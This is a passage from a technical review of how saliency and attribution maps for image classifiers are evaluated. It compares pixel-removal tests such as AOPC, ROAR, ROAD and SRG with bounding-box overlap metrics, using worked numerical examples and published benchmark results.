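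Replacing pixels can also push the network towards a particular wrong answer. Blücher and colleagues mention flat squares that make a network predict "checkerboard". The original class then loses probability because the squares resemble another class.

The shape of the removed area can reveal the class. If a map marks a bird precisely and the evaluator fills the marked pixels with grey, the fill leaves a grey silhouette of the bird. A network that recognises birds by their outline may still give the class a high score, and the precise map will then get a lower AOPC than one that marks a shapeless blob over the same bird. Blücher and colleagues found signs of this effect when they removed random regions of different shapes. When they filled the regions with flat colours or pixels from training images, the class score fell less for regions that followed the outlines of objects than for squares.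 They connect this to earlier work by Rong and colleagues on information that leaks through the mask.

A small change can also disrupt the network without removing any meaningful evidence, which makes the image an adversarial example. The 2020 review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* ran a perturbation test on two networks and filled the gaps by inpainting, which avoids obvious artefacts. Integrated Gradients produced by far the fastest initial fall in the output, so a benchmark that stopped early would have ranked it first, but its curve then levelled off. The review links this pattern to adversarial examples and reports that occlusion and LRP did not have this problem. On this reading, Integrated Gradients selected pixels where a slight change disrupts the network, while much of the real evidence remained in the image.

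Realistic filling therefore reduces the damage and can hide the silhouette, but the network may still be fragile at the pixels that a map selects. Fragility is a good reason for a map to mark a pixel if the user wants to know what small changes would alter the prediction, but not if the user wants to know what in the picture led to it.

### Retraining on the altered images

If the problem is that the network was never trained on grey patches, one remedy is to include them in training. Hooker and colleagues proposed this in 2019 as Remove and Retrain (ROAR). The evaluator computes a map for every training and test image and replaces the highest-scoring pixels with the mean colour. The evaluator then trains a new network on the altered training images, measures its accuracy on the altered test images, and repeats the process for each share of pixels removed. A larger loss of accuracy counts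 in favour of the attribution method.

Unlike AOPC, the procedure requires training new networks, which takes a lot of computation. Comparing ten methods at five removal levels would mean training 50 networks, or 150 if each is trained three times to average out random variation. The evaluator also needs maps from all ten methods for the whole training set, which for ImageNet is more than a million images.

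A more serious objection is that ROAR tests a different network from the one the maps explain. For the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow, a faithful map marks the snow, so the evaluator removes it from every picture. The retrained network can't use the snow, but it can learn to use the animals' faces, and its accuracy may stay high. The map would then score poorly even though it was right about the original network. ROAR measures how much information about the label remains in the data after the marked pixels are removed. Gevaert and colleagues leave ROAR out of their benchmark because they want to evaluate maps of a specific model.

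Retraining doesn't remove the silhouette either. If the maps trace the birds in bird pictures, the shape of the grey area reveals the label, and a network that sees thousands of these shapes during training can learn to use them. Gevaert and colleagues point out that the new network is not guaranteed to treat the masked pixels as uninformative. Retraining might even make the leak worse, because the original network was not trained on masked images.

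A variant that takes less compute is to train one network on images with random gaps and use it for both the predictions and the test, so that the maps explain the same network that the evaluator tests. But this only helps someone who can still choose how to train the model.

### Filling gaps from their neighbours

Remove and Debias (ROAD), which Rong and colleagues introduced in 2022, keeps the original network and is designed to make the filling harder to notice. It uses noisy linear imputation, which replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little random noise. Some of the neighbours are missing too, so the program solves for all the missing pixels at once.

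In a single row of pixels, suppose the known values are 100 and 160, with two missing pixels $a$ and $b$ between them. Using plain averages, the equations are

$$a = \frac{100 + b}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{a + 160}{2}$$

and the solution is $a = 120$ and $b = 140$. The gap becomes an even slope from one side to the other. The noise is there because a perfectly smooth slope would itself mark where the gap had been.

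Each altered image requires solving a system of linear equations and running the network once, so the amount of computation is far closer to that of ordinary AOPC than to that of ROAR. The smooth transition leaves no hard edge that would reveal the shape of the removed area. Large gaps remain a problem because a gradual change of colour across half a photograph looks like fog, which may be as unlike the network's training images as a grey patch is. The rule also assumes that neighbouring pixels carry little information about what was in the gap. If a bird's wing extends beyond the removed area, its colour will spread back into the gap.

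### Changing every pixel by one step

Nieradzik and colleagues avoid the large alterations altogether. They use the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a standard way of making adversarial examples, and change each colour value by one step on the scale from 0 to 255:

$$\delta_i = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\!\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right), \qquad \epsilon = \frac{1}{255}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, which rises as the probability of the class falls. The altered image looks the same to a person, but the network's class score usually collapses. The evaluator then undoes the changes in order of the map's scores, highest first, and measures the area under the curve of the recovering class score. A larger area indicates a better map. The evaluator excludes images on which the attack fails.

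The experiment covered 14 attribution methods and two reference maps, one random and one from an edge detector. It used ImageNet, a set of pet photographs and a set of chest X-rays, with five convolutional networks for each. Nieradzik and colleagues wanted the random map to come last and the edge detector second to last in every combination.

| Test | Random map last (of 15) | Edge detector second to last (of 15) | Mean rank agreement |
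|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 2 | 3 | 0.236 |
| Insertion on black | 11 | 4 | 0.353 |
| Insertion on blur | 12 | 12 | 0.432 |
| Adversarial changes | 15 | 15 | 0.466 |

The last column is the average of Kendall's τ over pairs of combinations, where τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Adversarial changes did best on every measure, although their lead over blurred insertion in rank agreement is small compared with the spread of the values. Their curves were also much steadier, with the class score rising or staying level at 97% of the steps. In the other tests, the score moved in the expected direction at 65% to 67% of the steps.

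The attack takes little compute because it needs only one gradient calculation per image. A stronger attack with several gradient steps raised the success rate on the X-rays from 95.8% to 100% but did not change the ranking.

The best methods were SmoothGrad, with an average of 0.562, and plain gradients, with 0.544. The best of the others was Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, with 0.496. Nieradzik and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad is the best map currently available, but their test gives gradient methods an advantage. When the change to a pixel is very small, undoing it lowers the loss by about

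$$\epsilon \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

The best order for undoing the changes is therefore close to the order of the absolute gradients. Since the loss depends only on the class probability, a gradient map of that probability gives the same order. This makes plain gradients nearly ideal by construction, and SmoothGrad is an average of gradients. On insertion with a blurred background, plain gradients ranked last of the 14 methods.

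This test avoids the damage by relying on the adversarial effect. It measures which pixels the network is sensitive to, with little distortion. But the elephant remains fully visible, so the result doesn't show which parts of it the network needed. The test is therefore a reasonable way to compare maps meant to show sensitivity, but a poor substitute for AOPC when the maps are meant to show contributions.

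### Forty strategies and how many rankings they gave

Blücher and colleagues examine how much the rankings vary with the details of removal. They combined five replacement rules, four numbers of regions per image (25, 100, 500 and 5,000) and two versions of ResNet50 to make 40 strategies. The rules filled removed regions with the dataset mean, a colour from the same image, pixels from a training image, the output of a classical inpainting algorithm or the output of a diffusion model. They used 100 ImageNet pictures to rank gradient saliency, a noise-averaged version of it, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input, LRP and a random order under each strategy.

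The 40 strategies produced 17 different rankings in MoRF order and 23 in LeRF order. Even with only three methods and two replacement rules, first place can change hands:

| Rule | MoRF ranking, best first | LeRF ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Training image | Integrated Gradients, LRP, saliency | LRP, saliency, Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion inpainting | LRP, saliency, Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients, LRP, saliency |

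Integrated Gradients ranks either first or last depending on the combination, so someone who wanted to promote it could pick a favourable combination and still report a correct result.

Blücher and colleagues propose comparing replacement methods with the reference-out-of-model-scope score, or R-OMS. The evaluator removes random regions and records the probability the network still gives to the class it predicted for the intact image. A high value means that the network can still use what remains of the image. Averaged over the whole run, R-OMS is the average height of the random-removal curve, which a careful AOPC benchmark already computes.

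The replacement rule had the largest effect on R-OMS, followed by the number of regions and the choice of network. The shape of the regions mattered least. Diffusion inpainting gave the highest values. Real pixels pasted from training images gave low values because they didn't fit the rest of the picture. Flat colours worked better with a few large regions, while inpainting worked better with many small ones.

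The two networks share an architecture, but the standard version's confidence fell quickly when pixels were replaced with the mean colour. The other had been trained on heavily altered images, and it still predicted the right class when most of the picture was grey. An evaluator therefore can't judge a replacement rule by how strange the altered images look to a person, because the same image may affect one network much more than another.

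R-OMS also predicted which rankings would agree. The MoRF rankings were fully consistent with one another when R-OMS was high. At low R-OMS, the random order beat established attribution methods in both directions, a clear sign that the test was broken. Blücher and colleagues measured how closely each ranking matched the most common one, and this agreement correlated with R-OMS at 0.79 for MoRF and 0.45 for LeRF.

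But a high R-OMS doesn't prove that a replacement rule is good. A rule that put the original pixels back would get the best possible value while removing nothing. A weak blur comes close to doing this, and so does an inpainting model that redraws the missing bird. The object-shaped regions described above also raised R-OMS, probably because information leaked through the mask. The score shows how much information the network can still use, but not whether it survived because the filling was harmless or because the removal failed.

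### Combining the two directions

The height of the random curve also limits how well each removal order can separate attribution methods. If a replacement rule destroys the class score whichever pixels are removed, the random curve is already near zero, and even an excellent map can't do much better in MoRF order. If the rule lowers the score only slightly, the random curve stays high, and a good map can't rise far above it in LeRF order. Blücher and colleagues confirmed this by measuring the separation between the methods' curves, which correlated with R-OMS at 0.88 in MoRF order and −0.92 in LeRF order.

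They therefore measure each direction from the random curve and add the two gains. Write $M$ for the area under the class-score curve in MoRF order, $L$ for the area in LeRF order and $R$ for the area under the random curve. The symmetric relevance gain (SRG) is

$$\mathrm{SRG} = (R - M) + (L - R) = L - M$$

The first bracket is essentially AOPC minus the AOPC of a random order. The random curve cancels out of SRG, and the highest possible SRG is 1 whatever the replacement rule. For a full run, SRG equals the Area Between Perturbation Curves, so in the four-region example with random colours it is 0.24 for map 1 and 0.05 for map 2.

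Anyone who implements SRG from the January 2024 preprint should check the sign. The preprint's formula for the area evaluates the network on the leading regions of the ranking, which in its notation are the regions that stay in the image. If the ranking runs from most to least influential, the "most influential first" curve therefore starts with everything covered and restores the most influential regions first. A good map then gets a large area, and the preprint labels this measure "higher better". But the SRG formula subtracts that area, which would make a good map's score negative (−0.24 for map 1). Sorting the ranking from least to most influential would correct the sign, but it would contradict the "higher better" label.

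The text describes curves that descend as regions disappear, and the better methods in the results have positive scores, so the removal reading must be the intended one. It also matches later usage: *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) removes pixels from most to least relevant and treats a smaller area as better. In code, SRG is the average class score under LeRF removal minus the average under MoRF removal, with the intact image excluded from both averages. AOPC measures drops, so with AOPC values SRG is MoRF minus LeRF. This gives a somewhat smaller result, 0.19 instead of 0.24 for map 1, because AOPC also counts the intact image as a step.

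### Does the combined score settle the ranking?

Across the same 40 strategies, SRG produced seven different rankings instead of 17 or 23, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring or low-ranked methods. SRG scores also varied less across the strategies. For LRP, the variance was 0.0005 with SRG, compared with 0.0110 for the MoRF gain and 0.0128 for the LeRF gain. SRG also requires less computation, because an evaluator can use classical inpainting, whereas a dependable MoRF ranking would need a diffusion model.

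Blücher and colleagues say that this resolves the disagreement. It clearly reduces the disagreement on 100 pictures and two closely related networks, but seven different rankings remain. Agreement between strategies also doesn't show that the shared ranking is correct, because a score could consistently rank methods in the wrong order.

The subtraction cancels a rule's overall harshness, which moves both curves up or down together, but it can't cancel differences in harshness between regions. In the elephant example with grey filling, removal in LeRF order might give map 1 class scores of 0.86, 0.54, 0.39 and 0.10, and map 2 scores of 0.86, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.10. Averaged over the four removal steps, map 1's class score would be 0.47 in LeRF order and 0.49 in MoRF order, while map 2's would be 0.59 and 0.40. SRG would therefore be −0.02 for map 1 and 0.19 for map 2. SRG favoured map 1 with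 random colours, so its ranking reverses, as AOPC's does, because grey filling hides the flank's importance in both removal orders.

The preprint's final comparison contains a small reversal of this kind. With classical inpainting and SRG, Shapley values that use the mean colour get 0.40 and LRP gets 0.35. With diffusion inpainting and the MoRF gain, the same two methods get 0.20 and 0.21. The second gap is tiny, and the two benchmarks differ in both the replacement rule and the measure.

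*MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026), a preprint that has not yet passed peer review, offers a better test because it keeps the combined score and changes only the replacement rule. It proposes an attribution method for VMamba, an image classifier that scans the picture in four directions. Kakati and Puhan compare this method with an older one, MambaLRP, on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, using the area under the LeRF curve minus the area under the MoRF curve. They chose the mean colour as the main replacement rule in advance, then repeated the comparison with blur. The table gives the 95% confidence intervals for the new method's lead, in logits.

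| Rule | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 0.22 to 0.35 | 0.03 to 0.16 |
| Blur | 0.003 to 0.118 | −0.03 to 0.09 |

Kakati and Puhan judge their method superior to MambaLRP on both networks when the mean colour replaces the removed pixels. With blur, they claim only that it is no more than 0.10 worse than MambaLRP on the smaller network and equivalent within that margin on the larger one. The order of the two methods doesn't reverse, but the claim of a clear improvement holds only with the mean colour. They had also used the mean colour to tune both methods' settings on a separate set of pictures, which may have helped their method more under that rule.

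A related problem arises with attribution methods that fill in pixels themselves, since their filling rule may match the test's. Blücher and colleagues computed Shapley values with four different rules and tested each version with each rule. Matching rules gave the best result or came within 0.002 of it. When the test used classical inpainting, the matching version led the others by 0.05 to 0.07 in SRG. Even the worst mismatch beat LRP, so matching didn't explain all of the Shapley values' lead over LRP. For Integrated Gradients on the smaller VMamba network, matching didn't help. When the test filled pixels with the mean colour, a mean-colour baseline scored 0.42, while random-noise baselines scored 2.54.

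## Computing overlap with a bounding box

An evaluator can compute box overlap from the maps and the annotated boxes, without replacing pixels or running the network again. But several different calculations are called box overlap or localisation, and they can rank the same maps in opposite orders.

### Five scores and what they reward

Pixel $i$ has score $a_i$, the box contains the set $B$ of $n$ pixels, and the whole image has $N$ pixels.

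The pointing game checks only whether a map's highest-scored pixel lies in the box, so the rest of the map doesn't affect the result. The map scores a hit if the pixel is in the box and a miss otherwise, and the benchmark reports the share of hits over all images.

Energy share uses every pixel. It divides the attribution inside the box by the attribution in the whole image:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{i \in B} a_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i}$$

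Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, call this the energy-based pointing game. Mokuwe, Burke and Bosman (2020), in *Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation*, call the same ratio the "saliency ratio" and also describe it as an intersection-over-union metric, which is a different calculation. A high ratio shows only that little attribution lies outside the box. Mokuwe and colleagues interpret a value of 1 as perfect alignment between the map and the box, but a map with a single non-zero pixel also gets 1 if that pixel is in the box.

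Large boxes catch more attribution by chance. The size-corrected energy share of Kohlbrenner and colleagues (2020) therefore divides by the fraction of the image that the box covers:

$$E_w = \frac{E}{n/N} = E \cdot \frac{N}{n}$$

A uniform map gets 1, and a map with twice as much attribution in the box as chance would put there gets 2.

Top-n box share ignores the size of the scores and uses only their order. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, take the $n$ highest-scored pixels, where $n$ is the number of pixels in the box, and compute the fraction that lies inside it:

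$$T = \frac{|\,\text{top}_n \cap B\,|}{n}$$

A map scores 1 only if it ranks every pixel in the box, including any background in the corners, above every pixel outside it. If a map marks only a dog's face, most of its top $n$ pixels have to come from elsewhere, and any that lie outside the box lower its score.

Intersection over union (IoU) first turns the map into a yes-or-no mask. The evaluator rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, keeps the set $M_t$ of pixels above a threshold $t$, and compares it with the box:

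$$\mathrm{IoU}_t = \frac{|M_t \cap B|}{|M_t \cup B|}$$

This penalises both marked pixels outside the box and unmarked pixels inside it. The result depends on the threshold, so some papers average over several.

### Two maps of 100 pixels

Suppose an image has 100 pixels and the box covers 20 of them. Map G gives one pixel in the box a score of 30 and the other 99 pixels 0.1 each. Map S gives 14 pixels in the box a score of 1 and the other 6 a score of 0. Outside the box, it gives 6 pixels a score of 1 and the other 74 a score of 0.1.

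The attribution in map G adds up to 39.9, of which 31.9 is in the box, so its energy share is 0.80. For the top-n share, the pixel with a score of 30 ranks first, and the other 19 places go to pixels tied at 0.1. If the program breaks ties at random, about 3.6 of those 19 will be in the box on average, which gives an expected share of $(1 + 3.6)/20 \approx 0.23$. Map S has 14 of its 27.4 units of attribution and 14 of its 20 highest-scored pixels in the box, so its energy share is 0.51 and its top-n share is 0.70.

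| Score | Map G | Map S |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 1 | 0.70 (expected, with random tie-breaking) |
| Energy share | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Size-corrected energy share | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Top-n box share | 0.23 (expected) | 0.70 |
| IoU at a threshold of 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.54 |

The first three scores rank map G higher and the last two rank map S higher. Both rankings are valid because map G is better at marking one place on the object, while map S is better at showing where the object is and roughly how far it extends. Reporting only one of these scores therefore means choosing which of the two abilities to evaluate.

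### Ties

Most sorting programs don't break ties at random. If the program takes tied pixels in reading order, map G's top-n share can range from 0.05 when the box is near the bottom of the picture to 1.00 when it is near the top.

Ties have affected published rankings too. In *Playing the Network Backward*, KernelSHAP, an approximation of SHAP, gave one score to each of about 80 superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels), so all the pixels in a patch tied. It won the pointing game with 0.961 because a hit required only one pixel of the highest-scored patch to fall on the object. When the paper instead tested one pixel drawn at random from that patch, KernelSHAP fell below a version of the paper's own method that had scored 0.855.

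### Negative scores

Energy share is a proportion only if no score is negative. Suppose the positive scores in the box add up to 10 and the negative ones to −4, while outside the box they add up to 3 and −7. The box then has a sum of 6 and the whole image a sum of 2, so the energy share is 3. Setting negative scores to zero gives 10/13, or 0.77, and taking absolute values gives 14/24, or 0.58. The first option measures how much of the evidence for the class lies in the box, and the second also counts evidence against the class. Either is defensible, but a benchmark should use the same one for every method.

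Top-n share also depends on whether the scores are signed or absolute because, as with AOPC, the two put the pixels in different orders. Schulz and colleagues list "Gradient" and "Saliency" as separate methods, presumably the gradient with and without its sign. Their top-n shares on ResNet-50 are 0.259 and 0.363, a larger difference than that between "Saliency" and Integrated Gradients.

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, add metrics that depend on the sign of the attribution. One compares the box with the pixels that have positive attribution. On a standard ResNet50, it ranged only from 0.33 to 0.38 across eight methods. If this metric is an intersection over union, a map with random signs would get 0.33 for a box that covers half the image, so these values may be close to chance. Another metric is the share of the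 attribution inside the box that is positive. Plain gradients scored 0.50, about what random signs would give.

### Offsets and smoothing

Adding a constant to every score doesn't change top-n share or AOPC, but it moves energy share towards the fraction of the image that the box covers. Adding 0.5 to every pixel's score in map S lowers the map's energy share from 0.51 to 0.31. Subtracting the lowest score has the opposite effect, raising map G's energy share from 0.80 to 1.00. Many plotting and benchmarking programs rescale each map using its lowest and highest values, so an evaluator should check whether this happens before or after the energy share is computed.

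*Score-CAM* compared eight methods on 500 ImageNet images with the VGG16 network. RISE had the lowest energy share at 36.3%, below even plain gradients at 41.3%. An offset may explain this low score. RISE weights its random masks by class probabilities, which are never negative, so nearly every pixel gets some positive score, including those far from the object.

Smoothing also affects the energy share and the top-n share differently. Blurring map G by replacing each pixel with the average of the 3 by 3 block around it adds no information about the network, but it turns the pixel at 30 into nine pixels at about 3.4. If all nine lie in the box, the energy share stays at 0.80, but the expected top-n share rises from 0.23 to 0.52. If the original pixel was in a corner of the box, five of the nine lie outside, so the energy share drops to 0.38, while the expected top-n share still rises slightly,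 to 0.30.

Methods with coarse maps, such as Grad-CAM, have some smoothing built in. Applying the same blur to every map before scoring would show how much of a method's lead comes from smoothness.

Some methods also have a setting that concentrates or spreads the map. *Playing the Network Backward* varies one such setting, the temperature, on a vision transformer. As the temperature rises from 0.3 to 1, the map spreads into the surroundings and the energy share on the object falls from 0.723 to 0.461. This drop is larger than the gap between many of the methods in the paper's main comparison.

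### Box size

Top-n share and the pointing game, like energy share, have a chance level equal to the fraction of the image inside the box. If the box covers 90% of the image, no method can beat a random map by much. Benchmarks therefore exclude images with large boxes, but with different cutoffs. Schulz and colleagues accept boxes that cover less than 33% of the image, while the *Score-CAM* experiment allows up to 50% and Wang, Fredrikson and Datta allow up to 80%. The *Score-CAM* comparison includes no random map, so a reader can't tell how far RISE's 36.3% is above chance.

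The size correction makes the chance score 1 for every image, but it also lets a few small objects dominate the average, because the highest possible score is 2 for a box that covers half the image and 50 for one that covers 2%. Suppose a benchmark has two images, with boxes that cover 10% and 50%. Method A has energy shares of 0.50 and 0.60, and method B has 0.30 and 0.90. On the plain average, B scores higher, by 0.60 to 0.55. After the correction, A has 5.0 and 1.2 while B has 3.0 and 1.8, so A scores higher, by 3.1 to 2.4. Reporting results separately for small, medium and large boxes avoids choosing between the two averages.

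### Several objects

A photograph may contain two dogs, each with its own box. If the evaluator uses only one box, a map that marks only the other dog scores as a complete failure. The usual remedy is to merge the boxes of the target class, counting overlapping pixels once. The metrics can still disagree after merging. If two separate boxes each cover 10% of the image and a map marks exactly one of them, its energy share is 1.0, its IoU is 0.5 and its top-n share is a little over 0.5.

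If a picture contains two dogs, the network may need only one of them to recognise the class, so a map that leaves out the other isn't necessarily wrong. Schulz and colleagues warn that their own method may discard some of the evidence in such pictures, because a second object of the same class is redundant. The *Score-CAM* experiment avoids this problem by using only images with one box for the target class. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but they apply only to such images.

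### Schulz and colleagues' comparison

Schulz and colleagues introduced top-n share to test their own method, Information Bottleneck Attribution (IBA). IBA adds noise to one of the network's intermediate feature maps and adjusts the noise at each position so that as little information as possible gets through while the network still predicts the class. A region's score is an estimate, in bits, of how much information still gets through there. The main version adjusts the noise separately for each image, and a faster version trains a second network to predict the right amount.

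They used the 11,849 images in the ImageNet validation set whose boxes covered less than 33% of the image. Random maps had a top-n share of 0.167, so the average box covered about a sixth of the image. They also ran a degradation test on the whole validation set, replacing square tiles with a constant value and measuring the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves. The table gives the results for tiles of 14 by 14 pixels and, for IBA, the setting that scored best on bounding-box overlap.

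| Method | ResNet-50: box | ResNet-50: degradation | VGG-16: box | VGG-16: degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBA, fitted to each image | 0.620 | 0.571 | 0.593 | 0.585 |
| IBA, predicted | 0.484 | 0.536 | 0.437 | 0.536 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.468 | 0.577 | 0.419 | 0.576 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.465 | 0.541 | 0.399 | 0.517 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.439 | 0.502 | 0.399 | 0.455 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.388 | 0.515 | 0.373 | 0.493 |
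| Integrated Gradients | 0.372 | 0.424 | 0.396 | 0.453 |
| Saliency | 0.363 | 0.305 | 0.393 | 0.362 |
| Occlusion, 14 by 14 | 0.341 | 0.231 | 0.358 | 0.404 |
| Gradient | 0.259 | 0.005 | 0.276 | 0.005 |
| LRP, ε = 5 | – | – | 0.441 | 0.467 |
| Random | 0.167 | 0.000 | 0.167 | 0.000 |

IBA beat the best older method on bounding-box overlap by a wide margin, 0.152 on both networks. On degradation, it was almost level with Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map. Schulz and colleagues chose IBA's settings by searching for the best degradation score, but ran the older methods with their inventors' recommended settings. This favours IBA on degradation, although it doesn't directly explain the lead on overlap. The smoothness of IBA's maps may contribute to that lead, since IBA blurs its noise mask and stretches its map from a coarser layer. Smoothness can't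 be the whole explanation, because Grad-CAM maps are coarse too and scored far lower.

The box and degradation tests rank methods more similarly on ResNet-50 than on VGG-16. The Spearman rank correlation between them, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.95 on ResNet-50 and 0.79 on VGG-16, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This calculation uses one setting of the image-fitted IBA and excludes the random map. On VGG-16, Guided Backpropagation ranks fifth of 14 methods on degradation but eleventh on boxes, while the LRP variant with ε = 5 ranks seventh on degradation and second on boxes. Schulz and colleagues included that variant because it did better on the box test than the more common one, so its high box rank partly reflects how they chose it.

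Guided Backpropagation's degradation score is also hard to reconcile with the randomisation check. On ResNet-50 the method beat SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, yet its maps stayed similar after Schulz and colleagues randomised a large part of the network's weights. They conclude that it does not explain the prediction faithfully. Its maps tend to highlight edges, and deleting regions with many edges will often delete the object, so a map can do well on degradation without depending much on what the upper layers have learned. Binder and colleagues showed that some similarity after randomisation is expected even from a faithful map, but Guided Backpropagation's result is still a reason not to treat a high degradation score as proof of faithfulness.

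Schulz and colleagues also considered energy share but rejected it because plain gradients came first on ResNet-50, where a few pixels with extreme scores dominated the sum, as in map G. If the sums included signs, cancellation between positive and negative gradients may have added to the effect. In the *Score-CAM* experiment, however, plain gradients came second to last on energy share, and Score-CAM itself led with 63.7%. The two experiments used different networks, images and box limits, so the safest conclusion is that extreme pixels can distort energy share and that an evaluator should check for them before relying on it.

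### Attribution outside the box that top-n share misses

Top-n share avoids the problem of extreme pixels by ignoring the size of the scores. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) object to this in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*. They imagine an object that covers a quarter of the image and three maps of it. The first map gives every pixel in the box a score of 1 and every other pixel 0. The second gives them 1 and 0.25, and the third gives them 0.25 and 0. All three have a top-n share of 1, although the second places much of its attribution on the background. Energy share would show this, since it falls to 0.57 for the second map.

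Their alternative is the Effective Heat Ratio (EHR). At each of several thresholds, the evaluator keeps the pixels above the threshold, adds up the attribution of those in the box and divides by the number of pixels kept:

$$r(t) = \frac{\sum_{i \in B,\; a_i > t} a_i}{|\{i : a_i > t\}|}$$

EHR is the area under the curve of these ratios as the threshold runs from 0 to 1. For the second map, a low threshold keeps the whole image and gives a ratio of 0.25. A threshold above 0.25 keeps only the pixels in the box and gives a ratio of 1.

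The definition can be implemented in two ways. Each threshold can keep a fixed share of the pixels, or it can depend on the scores themselves, for instance as a fraction of the highest score. Zhang and colleagues call the thresholds quantiles, which suggests the first, but their example makes sense only with the second. The first two maps rank their pixels identically, so fixed shares would give them the same EHR, yet Zhang and colleagues report a much lower value for the second map. The choice can reverse a ranking. With fractions of the highest score, map G gets about 1.00 and map S 0.64. Keeping the top 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100 pixels instead gives about 0.05 for G and 0.36 for S.

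EHR also depends on the scale of the scores, which is why the third map gets a lower value than the first. Multiplying all of the third map's scores by 4 would make it identical to the first. The third map is therefore worse only if the scores have a common unit, which most attribution methods don't provide.

Zhang and colleagues computed EHR on 1,000 ImageNet images whose bounding boxes covered less than 33% of the image. Their own method, a version of IBA that works on the input pixels, scored 0.476. Guided Backpropagation and extremal perturbation, a method that searches for the region of a given size that best preserves the prediction, both scored 0.421. The original IBA scored 0.356, Grad-CAM 0.283 and Integrated Gradients 0.155. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower scores of IBA and Grad-CAM to their coarser maps. For this test, they set extremal perturbation's region to 10% of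 the image because they knew all the boxes were small, but kept the default size for their other tests. They present EHR as a measure of how precise and readable a map is for people, and Guided Backpropagation's joint second place is a good reason not to treat it as a measure of anything more.

### Boxes and pixel masks

A rectangle rarely fits an object closely. The box around a husky includes the snow between its legs, so a map that marks that snow gets the same credit as one that marks the fur. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta also found many ImageNet boxes that missed some of the relevant objects or were much too large. A pixel mask, which labels each pixel as object or background, excludes the snow. All the formulas above work with masks if $B$ is the set of object pixels. Masks take more work to draw, so fewer images have them.

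Two papers from 2026 use masks from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with pixel labels. *Playing the Network Backward* chose masks because boxes give credit for attribution anywhere inside the rectangle. It also tested 2,743 pairs of an image and a labelled class from Pascal VOC, another photo collection with masks. On the ImageNet-S images, a different method led on each of its three overlap scores. The paper's own method had the highest energy share, at 0.711, and KernelSHAP led the pointing game. An averaged version of the paper's method led on a variant of top-n share that uses a chosen number of top pixels, but its lead over KernelSHAP was not statistically significant.

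*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) computes IoU with the masks and averages it over 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95. IDGI, a variant of Integrated Gradients that weights pixels by their squared gradients, ranked first or second on deletion but last on IoU for all six ImageNet networks. On ResNet101 its IoU was 0.021, against 0.129 for SmoothGrad, although SmoothGrad had the lowest insertion score of the six methods on that network.

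A likely reason is that squaring the gradients leaves a few pixels with very high scores. After rescaling, nearly all the others fall below even the lowest threshold, so the mask is almost empty, as with map G. Taking the square root of every score would enlarge the mask without changing the order of the pixels or the deletion result. A low IoU therefore doesn't show that IDGI ranks the wrong pixels first.

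Myana and colleagues also report pixel accuracy, the share of pixels that the thresholded map labels correctly as object or background. On ResNet101 it ranged only from 0.629 to 0.658 across all six methods, even though the highest IoU was more than seven times the lowest. Most pixels in these images are background, so a map that marks almost nothing still labels most pixels correctly. In the 100-pixel example, a blank map would have a pixel accuracy of 0.80 and an IoU of zero.

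## When box overlap is evidence of relevance

People who use box overlap to judge faithfulness argue that the network used the labelled object to recognise the class, so a faithful map should put its high scores inside the box around that object. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, point out that box tests assume the network relies only on what is inside the box, although networks are known to use the surroundings too.

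### The outside-inside ratio

An early study used boxes for the opposite purpose. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, who include several of LRP's developers, took the maps as given and used the boxes to measure how much a classifier relied on context. Their outside-inside relevance ratio divides the average score of a pixel outside the box by the average score of a pixel inside it:

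$$\mu = \frac{\frac{1}{N-n}\sum_{i \notin B} a_i}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in B} a_i}$$

As before, $B$ is the set of $n$ pixels in the box and $N$ is the number of pixels in the image. A high ratio means the classifier relied heavily on the surroundings. The ratio is only approximate, because the box around a slanted object, such as an aeroplane taking off, also contains a lot of background.

Bach and colleagues compared a deep neural network with a classifier based on Fisher vectors on Pascal VOC 2007. Fisher vectors are an older technique that summarises small local patterns from the whole image in one long list of numbers, which is then passed to a linear classifier. The Fisher classifier generally had the higher ratio, especially for boats and aeroplanes, which tend to appear with water and sky. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016) note in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models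 by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* that the neural network's ratio was low for aeroplanes and sheep, but that context played a much larger part in how it recognised chairs and sofas.

This ratio contains the same information as energy share. If no score is negative and the box covers a fraction $b$ of the image,

$$\mu = \frac{1-E}{E}\cdot\frac{b}{1-b}$$

For a box that covers 40% of the picture, an energy share of 0.80 gives a ratio of 0.17, and a share of 0.20 gives 2.67. Bach and colleagues would conclude from the 2.67 that the classifier relied on the background, while someone benchmarking attribution methods would conclude from the 0.20 that the method is poor. Either conclusion may be right, but the same measurement can't support both, because the first assumes that the map is faithful and the second assumes that the network used the object.

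Bach and colleagues tested their assumption by removing image regions in the order given by the Fisher classifier's maps. The class score fell faster than it did under a random order. This justifies a rough comparison between boats and bicycles but not a very precise one, since a map can beat a random order and still misplace a good part of its attribution.

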